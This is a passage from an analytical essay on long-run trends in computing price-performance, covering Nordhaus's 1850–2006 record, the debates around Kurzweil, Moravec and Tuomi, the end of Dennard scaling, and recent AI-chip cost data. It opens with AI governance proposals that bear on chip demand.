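Pachocki has acknowledged that perplexity, the proposed measure, is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it, so the proposal won't restrain anyone until companies settle those points.

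Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival company Anthropic, published a proposal for legislation a few hours before Altman and Brockman's essay appeared. According to Diario TI, he welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure but argued that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. Under his proposal, public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. At a doubling time of 1.7 years, price-performance rises by only about 10 percent in 90 days, so such a pause would hold back hardware only slightly. It could hold back AI research more if new models were making that research much faster.

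OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. These decisions show that companies can hold back despite competition. But OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and cited it in arguing for common rules, which supports Kurzweil's point that restraint is hard to sustain alone.

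### Politics and the demand for chips

New laws on AI depend on political support. Democrats won sweeping victories in the 2026 US midterm elections, and do Rosario writes that this could bring closer scrutiny of technology companies and new efforts to set safety rules for AI. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions.

Such rules would be a deliberate restraint, unlike the automatic kind Modis describes. One country's laws also don't control development elsewhere, and the rules would target AI rather than the price of computing. Voters might support strict rules for powerful models and still welcome cheaper phones, games and medical scanners.

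A limit on how computing is used can leave the price trend intact. If a law stopped companies from using AI to make certain decisions, chipmakers could still sell the same processors for other purposes, and computing power per dollar would keep rising.

The effect would be larger if the restricted use paid for much of the industry's development. Suppose designing a new chip costs $1 billion and making each one costs another $5,000. If a company sells a million chips, it must charge $6,000 each to recover its costs. If a restriction reduces sales to 100,000, the company must charge $15,000 each, so a dollar buys only 40 percent as much computing. The company might then decide not to develop the chip.

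AI now accounts for a large share of spending on advanced chips, so strict limits on building large models could slow gains in computing power per dollar, even if no law mentioned those gains. Mild limits probably wouldn't, because companies would still need many chips to run the models they already had. Export controls have a similar but smaller effect when they make chipmakers lose sales that they can't replace elsewhere.

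## What the price record shows from 1850 to 2006

The charts that Kurzweil and Jurvetson use contain few machines from before the Second World War. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus assembled a fuller record of prices and speeds for 253 calculating devices and compared them with a clerk working by hand. The cost of a calculation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, but almost all of that fall came after about 1944.

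### How to compare a clerk with a computer

Nordhaus defines one unit of computing power as that of a person who, calculating by hand, can add two five-digit numbers in about seven seconds and multiply them in about 80. No single test suits every later machine, so he links several measures in sequence.

For machines built before about 1944, he relied mainly on the time they took to add, because nearly all commercial calculators did nothing else. For computers built between World War II and about 1975, he used a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation. It combines calculation speed with memory, the length of the numbers handled and the time needed to read in data and print results. For later machines he used benchmarks, which are sets of standard programs that testers run on different computers. One from 2000 included chess, file compression and a simulation of air pollution.

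To get a cost per calculation, Nordhaus spread the purchase price over a machine's working life. He assumed 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, so a $1,000 computer costs about 10 cents an hour. He then added operating costs.

In 1850, a million seconds (278 hours) of hand calculation cost about $460 in 2006 dollars. In 2006, a computer did the same work for about $0.00000000006, which amounts to roughly 43 doublings of price-performance in 156 years. Measured against wages instead of prices, computing became 73 trillion times cheaper, because an hour of work in 2006 bought about ten times as many goods as in 1850.

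### The break around 1944

Nordhaus fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. His rates are compounded continuously, so a rate of decline of 37 percent a year lowers the price by 31 percent over twelve months.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (continuous rate) | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | more than 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years |
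| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years |

At these rates, about 41 of the 43 doublings came after 1945. The prewar figure has a standard error of one percentage point, so it is indistinguishable from no progress. In a statistical test for the year the trend changed, 1944 fit best, although the neighbouring years fit almost as well. Cost fell 37 percent a year from 1945 to 1980, halving every 1.9 years, and 64 percent a year after that, halving every 1.1 years.

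Other evidence points to slow progress before the war. The median machine from 1900 to 1939 did a calculation for about a fifth of what it cost by hand. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, taking 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers, while the operator took 120. An ordinary abacus user, however, was only slightly faster than someone with pencil and paper. Calculator sales still grew, with production rising from about 6,700 in the 1890s to 780,000 in the 1910s, so total compute increased quickly while price-performance hardly improved.

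Nordhaus's change of measure can't explain the break, although the break falls just where he switches from addition time to Knight's formula, and such a switch can create a false jump. He also tracked a measure based on addition time alone from 1900 to 1978, and it grew at almost the same pace as his index.

The early data are poor as well. Nordhaus and his research assistant Eric Weese found information on 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered only 12 reasonably reliable. Estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. A discrepancy that large could hide slow growth, but not a doubling every three years, which would have improved price-performance about 10,000-fold in 40 years.

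The break is further evidence against Jurvetson's claim, repeated in *Moore's Law over 125 Years*, that the world wars made no meaningful difference to the trend. Around the Second World War, engineers developed relay computers, vacuum-tube computers and the idea of storing a program in memory within a few years of one another. Rapid growth therefore began about 20 years before Moore wrote about chips.

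### Where Kurzweil's three-year doubling comes from

Kurzweil's figure of one doubling every three years covers 1910 to 1950, which includes several years of fast growth after the break. Moravec's figures, which Kurzweil drew on, show how much the doubling time depends on the first and last machines chosen.

| Start | End | Gain per dollar | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollerith tabulator, 1908 | ENIAC, 1946 | 25,000-fold | 2.6 years |
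| Hollerith tabulator, 1908 | Zuse 3, 1941 | 150-fold | 4.6 years |
| Hand calculation, 1892 | Zuse 3, 1941 | 50-fold | 8.7 years |
| Zuse 3, 1941 | ENIAC, 1946 | 160-fold | 8 months |

Half of the doublings between the tabulator and ENIAC took place in the last five years of that period. Starting from the tabulator also makes the progress look greater, because the tabulator delivered less computing per dollar than a clerk.

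Kurzweil's smooth fitted curve obscures the jump between the Zuse 3 in 1941 and ENIAC in 1946. His formula gives about 0.08 calculations per second for $1,000 in 1941, some 20 times what the Zuse 3 provided. For 1946, it gives about half of what ENIAC provided. Neither gap looks large on a logarithmic chart.

Even 8.7 years is much faster than Nordhaus's prewar trend. Part of the remaining difference comes from the choice of machines, because the best machines can improve while the typical one stays much the same. The Zuse 3 was the best machine of its day in Moravec's table, whereas Nordhaus fitted his line to good and bad devices alike, including ordinary office calculators.

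The results also depend on whether labour is counted. Moravec divides speed by purchase price, which leaves out the wages of the person pressing a desk calculator's keys. If a calculator cost $300 in 1909 and its operator earned $8 for a 50-hour week, then on Nordhaus's assumptions the machine cost 3 cents an hour and the operator 16 cents. Halving the machine's price would double calculations per dollar of hardware but reduce the full cost of a calculation by only 8 percent.

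Purchase price is the better measure of progress in hardware, but full cost better reflects what an office paid. The gap between them narrows once computers can run without constant attention. Neither measure supports a steady doubling of computing power per dollar every three years before the war.

### Testing for faster-than-exponential growth

A line on a logarithmic chart can also bend upward because growth accelerated gradually, without a sudden break. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested this with six data series that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The series cover storage, transmission and calculation, each measured both with and without regard to cost. Five go back to the nineteenth century. All six include only technologies that beat everything before them.

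The test fits the formula

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance and t is time. The numbers α and β set the level and slope of the curve, and λ sets its shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is positive, growth is slower than exponential. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, at which point performance becomes infinite.

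In all six series, λ was negative and statistically significant. The test also allowed for the tendency of neighbouring records to lie on the same side of the trend. Such records provide less evidence than independent ones, so ignoring this tendency would have overstated the certainty of the result.

Nagy and colleagues then compared four shapes: an exponential, two exponentials joined at a break, a double exponential and the curve that reaches infinity. A more flexible curve always fits better, so they used a score that penalises flexibility:

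BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities the fit can adjust, n is the number of data points, and L measures how probable the data are if the curve is right. Lower scores are better. In five of the six series, the broken exponential scored better than the curve that reaches infinity, and the double exponential scored worse than that curve in four. These differences were too small to choose between the three shapes. A separate test rejected the plain exponential in favour of a broken one in every series.

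This is evidence against Jurvetson's statement that computing tends to follow "a pure exponential". It is compatible with his and Kurzweil's double exponential but doesn't show that they are right, because a single break fits the same points about equally well. The estimated dates for infinite performance were too uncertain to mean anything.

Nagy and colleagues also suggest why growth might follow their formula. An innovation may need many separate advances, so that it arrives only when the slowest of them does. If the advances arrive independently, the date of the last one tends to follow one of three statistical distributions. With some further assumptions about cost, one distribution produces faster-than-exponential growth, one exponential growth and one slower growth. Since the mechanism allows all three, it can't predict which will occur.

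According to AI Impacts, Koh and Magee took most of their figures for computing per dollar from Moravec, so the test's result for computing doesn't independently confirm the shape of his chart. Nagy and colleagues themselves warn that a curve that fits the past may predict the future badly.

### What each shape predicts

The shapes that Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell apart lead to very different forecasts. The table extends several of these shapes 20 years past the end of Nordhaus's record.

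| Shape | Growth rate after 2006 | Gain in price-performance by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One break, in 1944 | Stays at the postwar average of 45% a year | 8,000-fold |
| Double exponential, using Kurzweil's formula | Keeps rising | 1.2 million-fold |
| Series of exponentials, next one slow | Returns to the 22% of 1975–1985 | 75-fold |
| Series of exponentials, next one fast | Returns to the 74% of 1985–1995 | 2.8 million-fold |

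They also imply different histories. If there was a single break, progress should have been slow until the 1940s and faster but steady afterwards. A double exponential requires acceleration throughout the century. Kurzweil's formula gives price-performance a continuous growth rate of 17 percent a year in 1900 and 28 percent in 1940, with faster growth in each decade after the war than in the one before.

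Nordhaus's record fits the double exponential badly. He finds almost no growth before World War II, and his growth rates later fall for three decades before rising sharply in 1985. None of the three declines is statistically significant by itself, so the slowdown is less certain than the accelerations of 1945 and 1985. Nordhaus couldn't determine what caused the slowdown.

A single break doesn't fully describe his record either, because of the second acceleration. A series of exponentials fits it, but can fit almost anything if one can choose where each begins. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They point out that if two trends are possible, a third may follow at any time, and they don't treat the breaks in their own curves as technological revolutions.

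The 1944 break is more convincing than a purely statistical one because electronic computers appeared at that time. The 1985 acceleration has no such obvious explanation. Nordhaus notes that the gains of the three decades before 2006 came from improving one basic design, with processors descended from a 1971 Intel chip. Growth can therefore speed up without a new computing technology, and anyone using a series of exponentials to forecast would have to explain what starts the next one.

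### How far the published records agree

AI Impacts compared the postwar growth rates in four published records. One is an earlier version of Nordhaus's study, from 2001. Another, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014), extends Koh and Magee's data. Two of the records count floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers whose decimal point can move.

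| Record | What it counts | Years to grow tenfold | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus (2001) | Standard additions and multiplications | about 5 | 1.6 years |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | Instructions | about 5 | 1.6 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Instructions | 5.6 | 1.7 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Floating-point operations | 7.7 | 2.3 years |
| Wikipedia | Floating-point operations | about 4 | 1.2 years |

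The records that count instructions or simple arithmetic agree closely. Sandberg and Bostrom's two results show that the unit matters even within one dataset. Over 50 years, a doubling time of 1.7 years gives a gain about 200 times larger than a doubling time of 2.3 years. AI Impacts considers the Wikipedia list dubious because many of its entries lack support and only two date from before 1990.

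The sources disagree about the period before the 1940s. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show price-performance rising about 250-fold in 48 years, or doubling every six years, while Nordhaus's 2001 version shows it falling. Both took much of their data from Moravec, so the difference probably comes from how they selected and measured the machines.

Nordhaus's 2007 study is stronger for this early period because he and Weese searched historical sources themselves. For later computers he used army manuals, Knight's work and a list by John McCallum. Sandberg and Bostrom also used McCallum's list, so their results aren't fully independent of Nordhaus's. But growth since the war has been far too rapid for errors in one shared list to explain.

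### Tuomi's objection and Kurzweil's reply

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued that chips had never followed a steady exponential trend. He wrote that Moore's Law couldn't be about to end, because it "never was valid".

Tuomi plotted every Intel processor from 1971 to the late 1990s instead of a few well-known ones. During the first decade, the number of transistors doubled about every 22 months, though irregularly. After Intel introduced its 80386 family in the 1980s, the doubling time was closer to 33 months, and within the Pentium families it was about 54 months. Transistor counts then rose rapidly, largely because Intel began putting fast memory on the processor chip itself. A Celeron released in June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, while a version released a couple of months later had 19 million, and memory accounted for most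 of the difference.

The date assigned to a chip can also change the trend. Manufacturers first sold 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that their sales would place them around 1983. If chip capacity doubles every two years, it grows about elevenfold in seven years. Dating some chips by their launch and others by their peak sales can therefore make uneven progress look steady.

Tuomi's evidence shows that progress was irregular, but it supports Moore's 1975 figure of a doubling every two years as a long-run average. Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. That is 14.2 doublings in 29 years, or about one every two years. The popular 18-month version is much less accurate, since it predicts about 1.5 billion transistors for 2000.

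Kurzweil replied to Tuomi in 2003 by comparing two computers he had used, which he said could not have existed if Tuomi were right. One, at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second. The other, which he had bought recently for $2,000, ran a billion instructions per second. If the first cost $4 million, price-performance rose 8-million-fold in about 36 years, before adjusting for inflation, and doubled every 1.6 years on average.

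Kurzweil's comparison of two computers is good evidence of enormous growth, which Tuomi hadn't denied. But it gives only an average growth rate, which would be the same whether price-performance had doubled regularly or stood still for years and then jumped. Kurzweil also accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology had grown linearly, but Muehlhauser and Rieber point out that Tuomi had never claimed this. In their view, Tuomi was using "exponential" strictly, to mean a constant growth rate, while Kurzweil was using it loosely.

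For Kurzweil's forecasts, a loosely exponential trend is often enough, because a few slow years make little difference to an average over several decades. Tuomi's concern matters more for predicting what computers will cost in five years. His data show that Intel processors got no faster, measured in instructions per second, for about three and a half years after 1982.

### The price of a calculation and the price of a computer

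Tuomi also argued that computer prices hadn't halved every 18 months. The studies available around 1990 put the decline at 20 to 30 percent a year after adjusting for quality. From 1990 to 2004, the US government's price index for personal computers fell 29 percent a year relative to other prices. Nordhaus's measure of cost per calculation fell faster, by 58 percent a year between 1990 and 2002.

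The gap becomes very large over long periods. *How has the price of a computer changed over time?*, a 2025 post on the blog The Shape of Code, describes the economist Robert Gordon's index of mainframe prices, which fell 922-fold between 1951 and 1983 after adjusting for quality. Nordhaus's rates imply that the cost of a calculation fell about 90,000-fold over the same years.

The studies measure different things. Economists often use hedonic regression, which estimates what buyers pay for each feature of a product. If two computers differ only in speed and the faster one costs $500 more, buyers are paying $500 for the extra speed. Economists can then estimate how much the price of the same set of features has fallen. Nordhaus leaves out most features and measures only the price of calculation.

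Much of a computer's price pays for things other than calculation. In late 2005, an Intel processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The difference paid for disk drives, software, assembly and other parts whose prices probably fell more slowly. But in Nordhaus's own example, removing these extras would change the rate of decline over four decades only from 45 to 48 percent a year, so most of the gap must have other causes. One he mentions is that the government's indexes were based on information about components, not on tests of how fast a computer ran.

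Estimates from hedonic studies also differ. Tuomi cites one study that found desktop computer prices fell 41 percent a year from 1994 to 1999, and another that found personal computer prices fell about 17 percent a year from 1995 to 2000. Hedonic regression works poorly when a computer can do something new, because that ability has no earlier price.

Measures of performance have similar problems:

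- **Different tests disagree.** Nordhaus compared 30 computers tested between December 1998 and November 1999. Performance per dollar grew 38 percent a year on one benchmark and 24 percent on another. Between 1992 and 2002, his own index grew 62 percent a year and a benchmark for personal computers grew 52 percent, which adds up to a nearly threefold difference in ten years.
- **Formulas reward different features.** In the form in which Nordhaus gives it, Knight's formula doubles a computer's score when its memory doubles. Moravec's formula uses the logarithm of memory, so the same change may add only about 3 percent.
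- **Manufacturers learn the test.** Tuomi reports that some wrote software to suit the benchmark programs, which partly measured their skill at doing so. The organisation behind the benchmark revised it in 1992 partly for this reason.
- **Tasks change.** A computer of 2006 could simulate nuclear physics, which no number of mechanical adding machines could practically do. Nordhaus therefore thinks his index understates progress, since it gives no credit for work that used to be impossible.

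Small errors could build up over a century when many tests are linked together, so Nordhaus checked the whole chain. His colleague Ray Fair had a Dell computer perform a trillion additions, which took 315 seconds, and 100 billion multiplications, which took 60 seconds. By Moravec's formula, these times make the Dell 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion from Nordhaus's linked tests.

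The agreement is reassuring, but the comparison includes more than speed. Judging by the times alone, the Dell was about 46 billion times as fast as a person, and the formula multiplies that by about ten to account for its larger memory and longer numbers. Without that factor, the total gain since 1850 would be about 40 doublings instead of 43.

Choosing only the best machine each year creates a different bias. As companies sell more models, the best one tends to stand further above the average by chance. Suppose price-performance typically varies by a factor of three around the average. The best of 200 models would then have nearly four times the price-performance of the best of ten. If the number of models grew from ten to 200, a chart of each year's best machine would show about two extra doublings even if the average model hadn't improved. This could noticeably distort a comparison over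 ten years, but it is minor over a century.

The fastest machine is not necessarily the best value. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002. Nordhaus estimates that a unit of performance cost about 34 times as much on Blue Horizon as on a 2004 Dell personal computer.

Kurzweil wants to know when $1,000 will buy as many calculations per second as a brain performs, so a price per calculation suits his argument better than the government's indexes. But that price is a poor guide to how much people benefit. Software often uses up the extra speed, and Moore complained that many tasks took longer on his 196-megahertz Pentium than on an older 60-megahertz machine with earlier software. Nordhaus thinks the value of an additional calculation probably fell about as fast as its cost, because people do the most useful calculations first.

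## Whether new chip designs have kept the trend going since 2005

Nordhaus's record ends in 2006, soon after chipmakers could no longer raise processor speeds as they had for three decades. They could still fit more transistors on a chip, but switching the transistors faster would have overheated it, so they turned to designs that do many calculations at once. These designs have kept computing power per dollar rising quickly for some work, above all AI, while general-purpose processors have improved much more slowly.

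### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM described how to shrink transistors without making a chip hotter. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (a measure of the charge needed to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the number of switches per second. Under Dennard's rule, engineers divide the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor k. Capacitance then also falls by a factor of k, and the transistor can switch k times as fast. Its power changes by

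(1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k²

Since k² times as many transistors fit on the same area, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With k at about 1.4, a new generation had twice as many transistors, each running 1.4 times as fast, so it did 2.8 times as much computing for the same power. The engineer Carver Mead had found something similar in 1967, when Moore asked him how small transistors could get. According to The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, he calculated that a chip's efficiency rose with the cube of the reduction in size. When k is 1.4, that also gives a gain of about 2.8 times.

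The rule works only if the voltage keeps falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when switched off, and the leak grows steeply as engineers lower the voltage at which the transistor switches on. By the early 2000s, they had little room left to lower it. If the voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink and speed up as before, each one uses as much power as its larger predecessor, so the heat per square millimetre doubles with every generation. Even at constant speed, the heat still rises 1.4-fold.

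Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, rose from about 5 million in the IBM personal computer of 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 billion. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Moore's Law continued after that, since it concerns the number of components, but extra transistors no longer came with extra speed.

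### Many cores, graphics processors and shorter numbers

Manufacturers first used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Two cores can do twice the work of one only if the work can be divided. Suppose a share s of a task has to be done in sequence and n cores divide the rest. The task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, named after the IBM computer designer Gene Amdahl, the sequential part of a task limits how much extra cores can speed it up. If a tenth of the task is sequential, ten cores make it 5.3 times as fast and 100 cores 9.2 times as fast, but no number of cores makes it ten times as fast. This limit matters less when people use more cores to do more work instead of finishing the same work sooner. For example, a film studio with 100 cores can draw 100 frames at the same time.

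Graphics processors (GPUs) take this approach much further. Engineers designed them to calculate the colours of many pixels at once. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, need similarly repetitive arithmetic. The core of AI computing is multiplying matrices and vectors, which are tables and lists of numbers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Machine-learning researchers began using GPUs for this around 2010, and Google later designed its own chips for it, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

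A general-purpose core must be able to run any program, so it uses much of its circuitry to work out what to do next. A specialised chip can apply one instruction to many numbers. In *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, Hennessy (2026) says one reason specialised chips won out is that they use less circuitry for control and do more arithmetic each time they fetch data from memory. As a result, they are poor at running programs full of decisions and exceptions.

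AI chips also use shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits, so more circuits fit on a chip. The numbers are coarser, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with about 4.3 billion for a 32-bit number. Neural networks tolerate this because each result adds up many products, and the rounding errors tend to cancel out. A long physics simulation may not, because errors can build up from one step to the next.

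Stacking is the newest of these methods. Huawei announced a design in May 2026 that folds a chip's logic into layers. The first product to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 53.5 percent more than before, according to 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026).

### Transistor counts and the plans for 2038

In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, presented the first results from a processor database that he has been building with researchers at MIT. He concludes that Moore's Law is "definitely slowing". His chart compares the number of transistors on general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 with a line that doubles every two years.

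Koomey's chart uses the geometric mean of transistor counts for each year's processors, whereas Our World in Data's *Moore's law* (2023) uses each year's highest count, up to 2021. These measures can grow at different rates. If one chip has 1 billion transistors and another has 100 billion, their geometric mean is 10 billion. If the larger count doubles and the smaller one stays the same, the highest count doubles but the mean rises only 41 percent. Some of the slowing Koomey sees could therefore come from companies selling more small processors. His chart also leaves out GPUs, which now include many of the largest chips.

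However, evidence from chip factories is consistent with Koomey's chart. Hennessy observes that the time between chip generations is increasing. In van Gerven's *CMOS goes 3D* (2024), Julien Ryckaert of imec, a Belgian research institute that plans future chips with the main manufacturers, explains that each generation's gains in speed and power have been shrinking for over a decade while costs rise.

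imec's 2026 roadmap makes it possible to estimate how fast density will grow. Manufacturers name generations after lengths, such as "2 nanometres" for N2 and "3 angstroms" (0.3 nanometres) for A3, but nothing on the chip has that size. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) recommends two real dimensions instead. The gate pitch is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and the cell height is one side of the small block of transistors that performs a basic logical operation. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of the area a block needs.

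| Generation | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

*The dates after 2026 are those in TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026). The last column is calculated from the two dimensions.*

The generation names suggest that lengths will shrink almost sevenfold, which would make chips 44 times as dense. But the dimensions imply that density will rise only 3.2-fold in 12 years, doubling about every seven years. At Moore's two-year pace, it would rise 64-fold in that time.

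Gate pitch stays at about 42 nanometres from the A10 generation, expected around 2030, until A5. Most of the later gain has to come from a new structure, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET). Chips use two complementary types of transistor, which now sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other.

The expected date for CFETs has moved back repeatedly. An earlier imec roadmap, described in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*, put them around 2032. In mid-2026 imec expected them around 2033, and in November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put commercial use at 2036, as 快科技 reports. IBM is more optimistic and thinks a stacked design it showed in June could reach mass production within five years. No manufacturer has announced a production date for CFETs. The date for A3 has also slipped, from 2035 to 2038 in little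 more than a year, according to Xataka's *Los chips de 0,3 nm tienen fecha definitiva*.

Improvements in speed are modest too. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expects its A14 chips to run up to 15 percent faster than N2 at the same power, or to use up to 30 percent less power at the same speed, according to 聯合新聞網's *0.3奈米技術 2038年實現…台積龍頭地位難撼動*. Dennard scaling gave each generation 40 percent more speed and twice the transistors.

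These dimensions describe one layer of logic, but imec also plans to stack several layers, each made with the process that suits it best. That could raise the number of transistors in a package much faster than one would expect from the table. But two identical layers cost about twice as much to make as one and hold twice as many transistors, so stacking saves space but may not lower the cost per transistor. Moore's original observation was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least.

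### What a dollar bought from 2000 to 2022

Slower growth in transistor counts needn't slow price-performance by the same amount, because a better design can get more work out of each transistor. Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. For general-purpose processors, they linked scores from three versions of a standard set of test programs and matched them with chip prices. For GPUs, they used Epoch AI's data on 32-bit calculations per dollar. They then fitted trends that could change in 2005 and 2015.

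Their tables label the yearly rates as percentages, but the figures are changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost, multiplied by 100. A rate of 9.0 therefore means cost fell 19 percent a year. The table below converts the rates into doubling times for price-performance.

| Type of chip | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
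| GPUs (from 2006) | – | 2.1 years | 3.7 years |
| Both, if GPUs reach 5% of use by 2022 | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 16 years |
| Both, if GPUs reach 50% of use by 2022 | 1.5 years | 3.3 years | 3.6 years |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in cost slowed only from the mid-2010s. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), moves the start of the slowdown to 2010. Their own estimates put it earlier still, since the doubling time for general-purpose processors more than doubled after 2005, a change that was statistically significant in three of their four tests. Adding GPUs barely changes the estimate for 2005 to 2015, because few people were using them for general computing.

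The 21-year doubling time is less reliable because it depends heavily on one of the four tests it averages. In that test, which measures the time to finish a single task with floating-point numbers, the cost of computing rose about 15 percent a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users, and later the pandemic's chip shortages, may have pushed up prices. Without that test, the average doubling time is about eight years, still far slower than before.

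The tests also show that the switch to many cores helped much more with running many tasks than with speeding up a single one. Between 2000 and 2022, the cost of computing fell almost 1,000-fold when measured by how many tasks a machine could finish in a given time, but only a little more than tenfold when measured by how quickly it could finish one task. Something close to the old trend therefore continued for much of the period for people with thousands of separate jobs to run, but not for those waiting for a single long calculation.

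### AI chips since 2023

Epoch AI's figure of 49 percent annual growth in the price-performance of AI chips since 2023 has a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. That corresponds to a doubling time between 1.4 and 2.3 years. The estimate covers 24 chips and counts each one in proportion to what buyers spend on it:

performance per dollar = Σ(speed × units sold) / Σ(price × units sold)

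Σ is the sum of the products over all the chips sold in a quarter. Speed is in bit-operations per second, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. Comparing only those two quarters gives growth of about 40 percent a year, somewhat below the fitted trend but within its interval.

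The average was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. These chips made up 20 percent of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79 percent a year later. Most of the gain came from this one change of generation, so the three years of data are a weak basis for predicting the next ten.

Some changes in computing per dollar come from prices, inflation and export controls rather than engineering. An H100 bought at the end of 2025 gave 25 percent more computing per dollar than one bought in early 2023, because its price had fallen from $30,000 to $26,000 and inflation had reduced the dollar's value. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls, delivered about a third as much per dollar as an H100, and leaving it out would raise the average for the second quarter of 2024 by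 about 8 percent.

Epoch AI takes chip speeds from manufacturers' specifications, which give peaks that real programs seldom reach. A chip often waits for data from memory, and software may not use all its circuits. If programs reach the same share of the peak on every chip, the growth rate is unaffected. If memory improves more slowly than arithmetic, as *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* suggests when it calls the supply of data the bottleneck in AI chips, the speed of real programs grows more slowly than the peak.

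Prices are harder to compare. Nvidia sells chips at a large profit, and Epoch AI uses the price Nvidia's customers pay. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips for their own use or rent them out, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis Google's TPU v6e gives 2.5 times as much computing per dollar as a GB300. The advantage would vanish if Google charged outside buyers two and a half times its cost. Using cost instead of sale price has little effect on the average, because the TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 together made up only 5 percent of spending in late 2025. It would affect a chart in Jurvetson's style much more, because such a chart plots only the best value.

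A longer comparison gives the same pace as the three-year trend. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 cost about a fifth as much as the GB300 of 2025 in constant dollars, but the GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast. Price-performance therefore rose 37-fold in about nine years, doubling every 1.7 years. Coyle and Hampton's figures give a much longer doubling time of 3.7 years for GPUs from 2015 to 2022. They counted 32-bit calculations on GPUs of all kinds, while the chips that Epoch AI compares devote much of their circuitry to calculations with shorter numbers.

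Using shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's bit-operations per second, but it may still benefit the chip's users. If a program that needed 16-bit numbers on the P100 can use 4-bit numbers on the GB300, it gets about 150 times as many calculations per dollar, a doubling every 15 months, instead of 37 times as many.

### Whether a new technology has taken over

Part of this history resembles the succession of technologies that Kurzweil and Moravec described. Companies were already selling GPUs for games when general-purpose processors stopped getting faster, and GPUs then supplied most of the growth. Price-performance for AI is now doubling about as fast as the average on Jurvetson's chart, once every 1.8 years.

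The shift to GPUs is less fundamental than the earlier changes of technology, however. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes in every kind of computer, so limits on the size of a tube no longer mattered. GPUs work alongside general-purpose processors and consist of the same silicon transistors, made in the same kinds of factory, so the limit on shrinking transistors applies to them too. Kurzweil's sixth technology, three-dimensional circuits, has begun to arrive as stacked chips, but those are also made of silicon transistors. Transistors stacked on top of one another are at least several years from the market.

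Specialisation also has limits. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halved the length three times, and only two more halvings are possible before each number is a single bit. Shorter numbers can therefore add at most another factor of about four to calculations per dollar. In 1975, Moore also estimated that "cleverness" could still add a factor of about four. Gains from removing unnecessary control circuitry will also end once there is none left.

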